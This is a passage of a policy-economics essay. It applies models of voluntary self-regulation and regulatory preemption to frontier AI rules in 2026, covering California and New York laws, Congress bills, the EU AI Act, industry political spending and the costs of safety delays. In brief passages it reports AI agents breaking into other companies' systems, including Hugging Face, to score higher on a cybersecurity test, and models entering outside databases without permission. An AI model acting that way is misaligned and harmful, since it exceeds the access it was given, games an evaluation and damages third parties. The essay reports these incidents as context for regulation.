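That contrasts with the toxic-release study, in which political climate made no detectable difference. But a governor's party affects the chance of new laws and can also change how strictly officials enforce existing ones. A company that emits more because it expects fewer inspections isn't responding to ρ.

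### Possible signs of a reversal

Most of these studies would have trouble detecting a reversal even if one existed. In the earlier table for Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, voluntary effort vanishes at middling passage probabilities, but a straight line fitted to the seven rows still slopes upwards, by 0.04 units of effort for each extra 10 percentage points of probability. A researcher who fitted such a line would report that stronger threats bring more effort, which is wrong for the whole middle of the range.

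Innes and Sam included the square of Sierra Club membership in their equations to allow for a curved relationship. In the participation equation, the squared term is negative and statistically significant. They conclude only that the effect of membership declines as membership grows, but their coefficients imply that it eventually turns negative. For a company with average releases, participation peaks at about 3.7 members per thousand residents in one version and about 3.0 in the other. The sample average was 2.4, and membership varied enough that some companies were past the peak.

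This is roughly what *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* predicts when campaigns become so cheap that firms give up on preventing them, but the evidence is weak. An equation with a squared term always has a turning point, so a steep rise followed by a plateau could produce much the same coefficients. Joining a programme is also different from cutting pollution. In the equations for releases, the squared term is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the turning point is higher, at about 5 members per thousand.

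Vidovic and Khanna cite two papers in which larger environmental group membership was associated with lower participation across the whole range. Bi and Khanna (2009) found that facilities in states with more Sierra Club members were less likely to join 33/50. Kim and Lyon (2011) found that larger environmental groups made companies less likely to take part in voluntary programmes, and attributed this to the risk of being accused of greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than they are.

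A company that fears that accusation might cut its pollution without advertising it, while one that has given up on preemption wouldn't cut at all. Participation figures don't distinguish between the two. A test for a reversal therefore needs to measure pollution, or whatever the restraint is supposed to reduce, separately from programme membership.

### Whether restraint weakens the demand for a law

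Preemption works only if voluntary effort makes a law's supporters less keen on it. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* test this directly by presenting people with voluntary environmental programmes and measuring how much regulation they then want. The researchers surveyed voters, activists recruited with help from the Audubon conservation society, and government officials. The issues presented to voters included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

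These are the right people to ask because, in the models, activists decide whether to campaign and officials decide whether to propose a rule. The experimenters also chose what voluntary effort each person heard about, so the results can't be explained by firms restraining themselves mostly in places where people are already hostile or satisfied. Modest programmes reduced all three groups' demand for much stricter rules, which supports the models' claim that firms can prevent a law by doing less than it would require.

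The experiments leave out the organising cost, k. Survey respondents can say whether they still want a strict law without having to organise a campaign for it. A real advocacy group can be less enthusiastic than before and still find a campaign worth k. So the experiments support the claim that voluntary effort shrinks the gain, but they can't show how often it shrinks the gain enough to prevent a campaign.

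Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that the effect can go the other way. In their two studies, company announcements of changes such as switching to cage-free eggs could increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. One explanation they consider is that the announcements prompt people to see the issue as one that needs regulation.

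The two sets of results may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler measured support for laws that would require the practice the companies had adopted, while the other experiments measured support for rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. A large company that goes cage-free shows that the change is affordable, which makes it easier to support requiring it of every egg producer. The company's change may also make a much stricter law seem unnecessary.

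On this reading, a firm's voluntary effort could lead people to want a less strict law while making it more likely that some law passes. A firm that has already made the change might be content with that, like the firm in the earlier example that supports a mandate because it costs its rivals more. For a firm that wanted no law, the announcement would be a mistake. The preemption models don't allow for this, because the advocates in them already know how much each unit of effort is worth and learn nothing from what firms do.

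Officials' behavior also provides evidence. Innes and Sam followed 1,257 facilities and estimated that by 1995 joining 33/50 had reduced inspections by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the method, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 percent, although the EPA had said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement. This resembles Fleckinger and Glachant's model, in which the regulator pushes less hard when a firm has already done part of the work. But these officials were enforcing existing law, and the estimates don't show that they, or anyone in Congress, became less interested in passing a new law.

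### Predictions that these studies leave untested

None of these studies tests the most distinctive prediction of Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, the gap at middling odds. A test would need many proposed laws of roughly the same strictness and organising cost, with chances of passing that ranged from slight to near certain, and a measure of the effort firms made before each vote. Close elections might help, because they can suddenly change a bill's prospects for reasons that have little to do with the industry. The important comparison would be between bills that went from unlikely to even odds and bills that went from even odds to nearly certain.

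The studies also don't separate the strictness of a threatened rule from its probability. The EPA's second proposal for metal finishers was stricter than the first, but it came six years later, when companies may also have thought the rule more likely. If they did, their response can't show which change mattered. Policymakers need to know, because in Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, making a law harsher can end voluntary effort, while making it nearly certain restores that effort.

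None of these studies includes the blocking cost, B. If cheap lobbying replaces restraint, then when two industries face equally likely and equally strict laws, the one that can block its law more easily should restrain itself less. None of the studies makes that comparison. Leaving out B may also distort their other results. Suppose that states with many conservation group members tend to elect legislators whom industry finds hard to win over. Firms in those states would restrain themselves more because lobbying works badly there, but a researcher who ignored lobbying would attribute the whole difference to cheap campaigns.

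Successful preemption is hard to observe, too. If firms restrain themselves just enough to prevent a campaign, nobody introduces a bill, and the case never enters a dataset of proposed laws. An industry whose critics could never have afforded a campaign is missing from the dataset as well. The two cases differ only in the firms' voluntary effort, so a researcher has to start from a list of industries, including those that nobody has tried to regulate, instead of a list of bills.

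## How likely, strict and easily blocked rules for frontier AI are

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, face possible rules from the US Congress, American states and the European Union. The four threat quantities differ so much between these jurisdictions that treating them as one regulatory threat makes little sense.

The table's estimates for early December 2026 are rough judgements based on little evidence. The probabilities of passage are the least certain, because legislatures have decided on only a handful of frontier AI laws.

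| | US Congress | US states | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage probability ρ | About 27% by January 2029 for audits and incident reports (plausibly 5–50%), about 6% for a power to block models | Better than even for disclosure laws in large Democratic-led states, low for much stricter ones | Already law |
| Strictness M | Ranges from disclosure to blocking models | Low, close to existing practice | Moderate, with large fines |
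| Organising cost k | Very low for a bill, higher for a vote | Low | High for a new law, lower for enforcement |
| Blocking cost B | Low while a veto is likely, but rising | Low for strict bills, higher for mild ones | High for repeal, unclear for enforcement |
| Reliability | Weak | Fair for disclosure, weak otherwise | Good for ρ, weak for the rest |

### California and New York settled for less

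California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Much of the industry opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

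Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose report proposed a different approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows this approach.

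Something similar happened in New York in 2025. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Bill | Main duties | Largest fine | Outcome |
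|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | Safety plan, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million | Amended |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force |
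| RAISE Act as signed (December 2025) | Much like SB 53, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 2027 |

For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, so the maximum penalty fell about tenfold in both states. Only the milder versions became law. This is the trade-off in Lyon and Maxwell's taxation model, where a regulator accepts a less strict rule to improve its chance of passing.

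The comparison is imperfect, though, because Newsom had an expert report in 2025 that he lacked in 2024, and AI had advanced for another year. The industry also spent far more on politics in 2026 than in 2024, yet the proposals in Congress that autumn were stricter than either state law. Industry resistance seems to have weakened the rules two governors would sign, while public alarm made legislators willing to propose stricter ones.

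AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Three laws in about a year suggest that a disclosure bill with a determined sponsor has a good chance in a large Democratic-led state. But reports are written about enacted laws and rarely about bills that die in committee, so anyone who judges by these three laws will overestimate ρ.

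### Laws that write existing practice into statute

Before any American law required it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing policies on how they would handle dangerous capabilities. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point while arguing for a national transparency standard. SB 53 then required large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so M was close to V for the companies that already had one.

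In the preemption models, a law never requires only what firms already do, because no group would pay for a campaign to win just that. Either firms' voluntary effort prevents the law, or firms do nothing voluntarily and the law requires something new.

The models leave out the possibility, discussed in the section on promises, that a company will rewrite its published policy. Suppose companies already do 0.4 units of effort and campaigners see a 30 percent chance that they will stop. A law that fixes effort at 0.4 is then worth 0.12 to the campaigners. If it's 90 percent likely to pass, a campaign is worth about 0.11, roughly twice its cost of 0.05. The law costs companies nothing if they would have kept their promise anyway, so its expected cost to them is 0.3 × 0.16, or 0.048, compared with 0.16 for an industry starting from nothing. Companies therefore have much less reason to fight such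 a law, and it passes more easily.

A law also applies to developers who made no voluntary commitments, and it can let officials check claims that outsiders previously had to take on trust.

So voluntary effort probably made these laws easier to pass, and it set how strict they were. Dana and Nadler's experiments also suggest this, since company announcements could raise support for laws requiring the announced practice. It is harder to say whether the companies' policies also prevented stricter laws. Several companies already had such policies when SB 1047 passed the legislature, so the policies did not satisfy the legislators, though they may have helped to satisfy Newsom.

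### Congress has tied safety duties to federal override

Federal override, in which Congress cancels state AI laws, could cost the industry less than fighting those laws state by state. Suppose ten states would each pass a different law that costs companies $20 million a year. Companies would need ten campaigns to block the laws one at a time, but a single federal act would block them all and save $200 million a year.

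The first attempts to block state AI laws offered nothing in return. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself.

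In 2026, the proposals began to combine federal rules for developers with limits on state laws. A bipartisan House draft released in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The draft included audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, though one of the draft's two authors, Lori Trahan, was a Democrat.

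Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, tried again on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set heavier duties for larger developers, including independent audits and incident reports, under a uniform national standard. Trahan was among its five original cosponsors.

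Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while again overriding state laws.

Dozens of other AI bills were before the House and Senate by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive frontier AI law, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

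These trades complicate the idea that ρ depends on how much the industry stands to lose. Adding an override of state laws to a safety bill lowers that loss, which should soften the industry's opposition, but it also gives supporters of regulation a reason to oppose the bill. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published a September letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of advocacy groups. The coalition wanted binding federal standards that states could go beyond, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. A compromise bill can therefore fail because each side would rather keep the present situation than accept the part it dislikes.

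### What Amodei proposed in November

The strictest detailed proposal of the autumn was an essay, not a bill, by the head of a frontier company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation built on five principles.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles that Anthropic's CEO proposed. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without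 human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

SB 53 requires none of the last four. M in this outline is several times higher than in any American law, measured by what a company would have to change, and the speed limits would delay companies as well as cost them money.

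Much still depends on the threshold for blocking a model. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would have allowed blocking only for models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Few models would ever reach a threshold this high, so a power that sounds severe can be mild in most years, and the list of powers in a bill is a poor guide to M.

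The outline has found few allies so far, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says it was received coolly outside Anthropic. Still, a leading member of the industry has asked for a strict law, whereas in the models the industry opposes every law.

### What the midterms did to the odds

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control on January 3. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the party could hold as many as 56 seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan for AI regulation from the first day and suggested that the Senate consider banning AI systems that improve themselves.

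One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan to require independent evaluation and hold developers liable (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A spokesperson for the other, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority.

Krehbiel's theory of pivotal votes suggests that the election changed less than this activity implies. If Democrats hold 56 seats and all vote together, they still need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and eleven Republicans plus two thirds of the House to override a veto. Democrats now control which bills come up, which matters, but in both cases the pivotal senator is still a Republican who did not run on regulating AI.

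It also left Donald Trump in office, and his position shifted during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

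Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. But Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen how their inaction hurt them and may cooperate.

A rough calculation shows how much a bill's chances depend on the president. Suppose a moderate bill requiring audits and incident reports has a 90 percent chance of passing the House, then a 60 percent chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate, and then a 50 percent chance of becoming law, by signature or veto override. Multiplying these gives a 27 percent chance overall. If a veto were certain and Congress had a 10 percent chance of overriding it, the overall chance would fall to about 5 percent. If Trump were 90 percent likely to sign, it would be about 49 percent.

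If a bill with a power to block models and a speed limit has a 70, 30 and 30 percent chance of passing its three steps, its overall chance is about 6 percent. The individual figures are not reliable, but they help show that one person's attitude can move ρ for the same bill from about 5 percent to about 50 percent.

Lyon and Maxwell's simulations covered uncertainty about the organising cost, k, but not about ρ. In their basic example, an industry that knew ρ was 90 percent would preempt at a cost of 0.198, because doing nothing would cost 0.225. Suppose instead that the president might change course, so that ρ will turn out to be 90 percent or 5 percent, with equal chances, and that campaigners will find out which before they act.

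At 5 percent they stay out anyway. The industry's expected loss from doing nothing is therefore only half of 0.225, or about 0.11, so it volunteers nothing. Preemption would be worthwhile only if the industry were at least about 88 percent sure that the threat was the strong one. A president who sounds hostile to AI companies one week and friendly the next may get less restraint from them than a steadier one, even if the average message is the same.

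Outside legislation, the White House has relied on voluntary measures. Amodei mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that called for evaluators inside companies across the industry. The coalition that wrote to the Senate called voluntary transparency commitments progress but noted that companies decide how far they go.

### The European Union has already legislated

For the main European rules, ρ is one because the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

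The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

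The Act's duties are less unusual than its fines, because here too legislation gave legal force to things that some firms were already doing. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it with companies and other groups. Its chapter on safety and security asks for a written framework with risk thresholds, evaluations and safeguards, much like the policies that leading companies had already published.

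The code looks like a negotiated agreement, but unusually, the law behind it is already certain. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a law that is certain to apply leaves no room for a deal. The code survives because it gives companies a clearer way to comply with the law, rather than a way to avoid it. Most leading developers signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

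The EU AI Act is already law, so opponents have to get it repealed, delayed or softened. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, while leaving the main duties on general-purpose models in place. The timetable can therefore move under pressure, but changing the text requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so the law is hard to block formally.

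Influencing how strictly the Commission enforces the rules could be much cheaper and would leave fewer traces. Until the Commission has decided several contested cases, the real M in Europe could be anything from a paperwork requirement to the strictest regime in the world.

Campaigners who want a stricter European law face a high k, because only the Commission can formally propose one. They should face a lower k if they want the present law enforced, because the staff and legal powers already exist and an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model.

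### What the industry has paid to resist

Registered lobbying is the smaller part of what AI companies spend to influence policy. In federal disclosure filings for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million, but much of that concerned matters other than frontier models.

Election spending was far larger. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle.

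The money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. When an industry funds both sides, blocking a law costs it more, because the money spent against the law has to overcome the money spent supporting it.

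The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending may have changed who holds the seat but not how they will vote on AI.

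Spending eight million dollars on one candidate could still have been worthwhile if it persuaded a hundred other state legislators to leave the subject alone, though that effect would be almost impossible to detect. In July, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides moved into state elections as well.

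After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on one such race was $4.8 million, from groups linked to Leading the Future in support of the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won.

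A high success rate in safe seats is weak evidence of influence, as White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* about Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White argues that such groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the results have reduced that fear. If so, the cost of blocking rules rose in November, because the same threat to spend money now frightens fewer lawmakers.

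Some people involved think the spending provoked a backlash. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises the spread of data centres.

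Claypool's explanation is as much a rival to the backlash theory as a version of it. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the midterms, and they would probably have done so without any super PACs. Republicans in general also did badly that day, and most of those backed by either AI network lost, including the ones the pro-regulation side supported. The results show that the money failed to overcome hostility to AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the money caused any of that hostility.

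Even a modest risk of backlash can make lobbying a bad choice. In the earlier example, lobbying stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed about one in five, if the outcry would also make the law stricter. Federal proposals got stricter in 2026, although safety incidents are a more likely cause than advertisements.

### Comparing the spending with what a law would cost

Spending S to oppose a law is worthwhile if it cuts the probability that the law passes by more than S/C, where C is what the law would cost the industry. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and ended the election cycle with just over $20 million, so it spent roughly $80 million.

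| Cost of the law to the industry | Cut in ρ that justifies $80 million |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 80 percentage points |
| $500 million | 16 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 8 percentage points |
| $5 billion | 1.6 percentage points |

A disclosure law in the style of SB 53 probably belongs in the top row or above it. The leading companies already do most of what it asks, and $8.1 million would pay eight of its maximum fines. The campaign against Bores makes financial sense as resistance to what might follow such a law, such as audits, liability or a speed limit, but not as resistance to the law alone. If a waiting period cost the leading companies a few percent of a year's revenue, they would lose billions of dollars, so it would be worth spending $80 million to reduce the odds of one even slightly.

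(The donors may not be making this calculation at all. Investors in many AI start-ups would lose from rules that a large developer could easily absorb, so the C that matters to them may be quite different from the frontier companies' own.)

How hard it is to block a rule also depends on the institution. In California and New York, opponents of strict bills needed to persuade only the governor. In Congress they benefit from the filibuster and the veto, so at present the easiest way to stop a strict federal law is to keep President Trump from supporting it. B is therefore low for Congress, despite the industry's poor election results. It would rise sharply if Trump settled on supporting guardrails, or if the next president favoured them.

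### What campaigners have to spend

Organising has become much easier since the debate over SB 1047, largely because campaigners can now point to real incidents instead of having to persuade people that they could happen. The coalition's letter to the Senate cites a wave of incidents involving groups of AI agents in the summer of 2026, along with several whistleblowers' accounts. Ziosi mentions models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

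In November, more than half of midterm voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). But the question combined AI with data centres. A voter who worries about electricity bills might not care whether a company tests its models for biological risks, so a campaign for frontier safety rules can count on only some of these voters.

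Established organisations also lower k, because they already have members and staff. The signatories of the September letter include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and specialist AI groups.

Some of the money comes from the industry. Sledge reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. In the models, the advocacy group pays k, and firms want k to be high. But a firm that wants its rivals regulated, or sincerely thinks the rules are needed, has a reason to pay part of k.

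On July 28, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not endorse a particular bill, so it doesn't bear directly on ρ. But staff can vouch for risks that outsiders struggle to document, which saves campaigners a good deal of money on persuasion. The letter also counts against the assumption in De Bettignies and Robinson's model that responsible employees are content to do good work under lax rules.

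In Congress, k depends on the legislative step. Introducing a bill takes almost no effort, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) predicts many of them. Getting a vote in both chambers is harder, since AI bills will compete with each other and with all other business. Control of committees should help, because Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track the AI investigations that members have already promised. These may use public money to uncover evidence that campaigners would once have had to find themselves.

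The preemption model depends on the ratio of k, the cost of campaigning for a law, to the law's value to campaigners. For AI that ratio must be tiny, because people who believe that a law would reduce the chance of a catastrophe value it at far more than the tens of millions of dollars that a national campaign costs.

If k were 1 percent of the value of the full mandate, Lyon and Maxwell's condition implies that the industry would volunteer nothing at any ρ between about 1 and 98 percent. Every estimate for Congress in this section falls inside that range. A modest concession would not satisfy campaigners who want the mandate so much and can fight for it so cheaply, so companies would gain nothing by offering one. Weak laws are an exception, because campaigners value them less, which makes k a larger share of that value. The frontier companies nevertheless do a fair amount of voluntary safety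 work, so either they expect some other benefit from it or it costs them less than it does in the model.

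## What safety effort costs frontier AI companies and how they differ

Some safety work at frontier AI companies probably pays for itself. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. In the models, a practice that earns back its cost through recruitment isn't voluntary effort, because a company would adopt it without any threat of a law. This may partly explain why companies do safety work that would never satisfy campaigners.

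It doesn't explain slowing down, which costs a company much more.

### Cheap effort and costly effort

The dollar figures below are rough guesses, based on the assumptions that a technical employee costs $1–2 million a year and that the next model would bring in $10 billion in its first year.

| Effort | Rough cost | Who can check it | How a company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and test results | A few million dollars a year | Anyone, though only on paper | Rewrite the document |
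| Giving outside evaluators the access of an employee | Staff time and some risk of leaks | The evaluators | End the access |
| Moving 100 technical staff to safety work | $100–200 million a year, plus slower progress | Insiders | Move them back |
| Delaying a training run by six weeks | $70 million to $1.2 billion | Insiders | Catch up on the next run |
| Holding back a finished model | Up to about $200 million a week | Anyone | Release it |

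Anthropic has recently taken a step in every row of the table. In September, Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November he announced the training delay, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from capabilities teams to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

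OpenAI has also slowed down, but after an accident. In the summer, a swarm of its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

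### What six weeks costs, and what it buys

The delay moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the time would go mainly towards protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him arguing that the delay is a real sacrifice because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

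The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay adds very little safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) puts the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, using the AI models the company already has.

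The group expects more from another of Anthropic's promises. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later models. Amodei's outline for legislation would extend the wait to 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran similar cases through the AI Futures Project's latest model, so their figures aren't an independent check.

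| Measure | AI Futures Project: delay to full automation of AI research | AI Futures Project: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in the AI Futures figures) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The estimates assume that the company applies the wait to every improvement for years. Even so, they suggest that the length of a delay is a poor measure of effort, because a six-week delay to one training run gains a few days, while a repeated two-week wait could gain a month.

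They also affect the estimated cost. The $70 million figure in the table of costs is based on Anthropic's research falling behind by only two or three days, so that its rivals gain only that much on it. The $1.2 billion figure is based on the finished product reaching customers six weeks late. Amodei may be right about the commercial sacrifice and Lifland about the safety benefit, since customers buy finished models while dangerous capabilities depend on all the research. If both are right, the delay is a rather expensive way to gain time.

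Investors didn't treat Anthropic's training delay as expensive. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had been publicly traded for only 11 days, and one day's movement in a new share can have many causes. But a rise that large would be unlikely if many investors believed the company had just given up its lead.

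### How the cost of delay rises when rivals are close

Most of the pollution models assume that each unit of effort costs more than the last. Delay in a race probably follows a different pattern. Suppose a company is eight weeks ahead, each week of delay costs it $100 million in sales, and losing first place costs another $2 billion. Seven weeks of delay then cost $700 million, eight cost $2.8 billion, and the ninth adds only $100 million more. The company will delay fairly readily up to the edge of its lead and then refuse to go any further. (A six-week delay by a company that puts its rivals a few months behind fits this, though one case proves little.)

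The case for preemption is weaker if each additional unit of safety effort costs no more than the last. In Lyon and Maxwell's preemption model, the range of passage probabilities (ρ) at which the industry volunteers nothing widened from 17–75 percent to 11–89 percent when every unit cost the same. The range would be about 10–95 percent if each unit cost less than the last, with total cost following the square root of effort. Costs could fall this way because a company that has already lost its lead has little left to protect.

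A bigger difference is that delaying alone costs a company more than delaying along with its competitors, whereas the models assume that voluntary effort costs no more than mandatory effort. When a law makes every company wait, none of them falls behind the others. Suppose a delay costs a company 100 if it acts alone and 20 if every company must delay. Even if the law were certain to pass, it would cost the company only 20, so no threat of a law would persuade the company to delay voluntarily.

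The same company might still support the law. If it values the extra safety at 30, it will refuse to delay alone but will accept a rule that binds everybody. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" in the Axios headline. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind without making anyone safer.

### Whether outsiders can see the effort

A reader replying to StanislavKrym asked whether anybody could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it gives a campaigner little to rely on.

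This kind of doubt raises an honest company's costs. In the earlier example with ρ at 90 percent, if campaigners think there's a 5 percent chance that the effort isn't real, the industry must do 0.467 units instead of 0.444 to satisfy them. Once the doubt passes about 6 percent, preemption is no longer worthwhile for the industry. The limit is about 12 percent when the doubt is whether the industry will later drop its promise. It is higher because an industry that drops its promise at least saves the money.

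This makes embedded evaluators valuable apart from what they find. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. They can also reveal awkward facts. According to ABC News, the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

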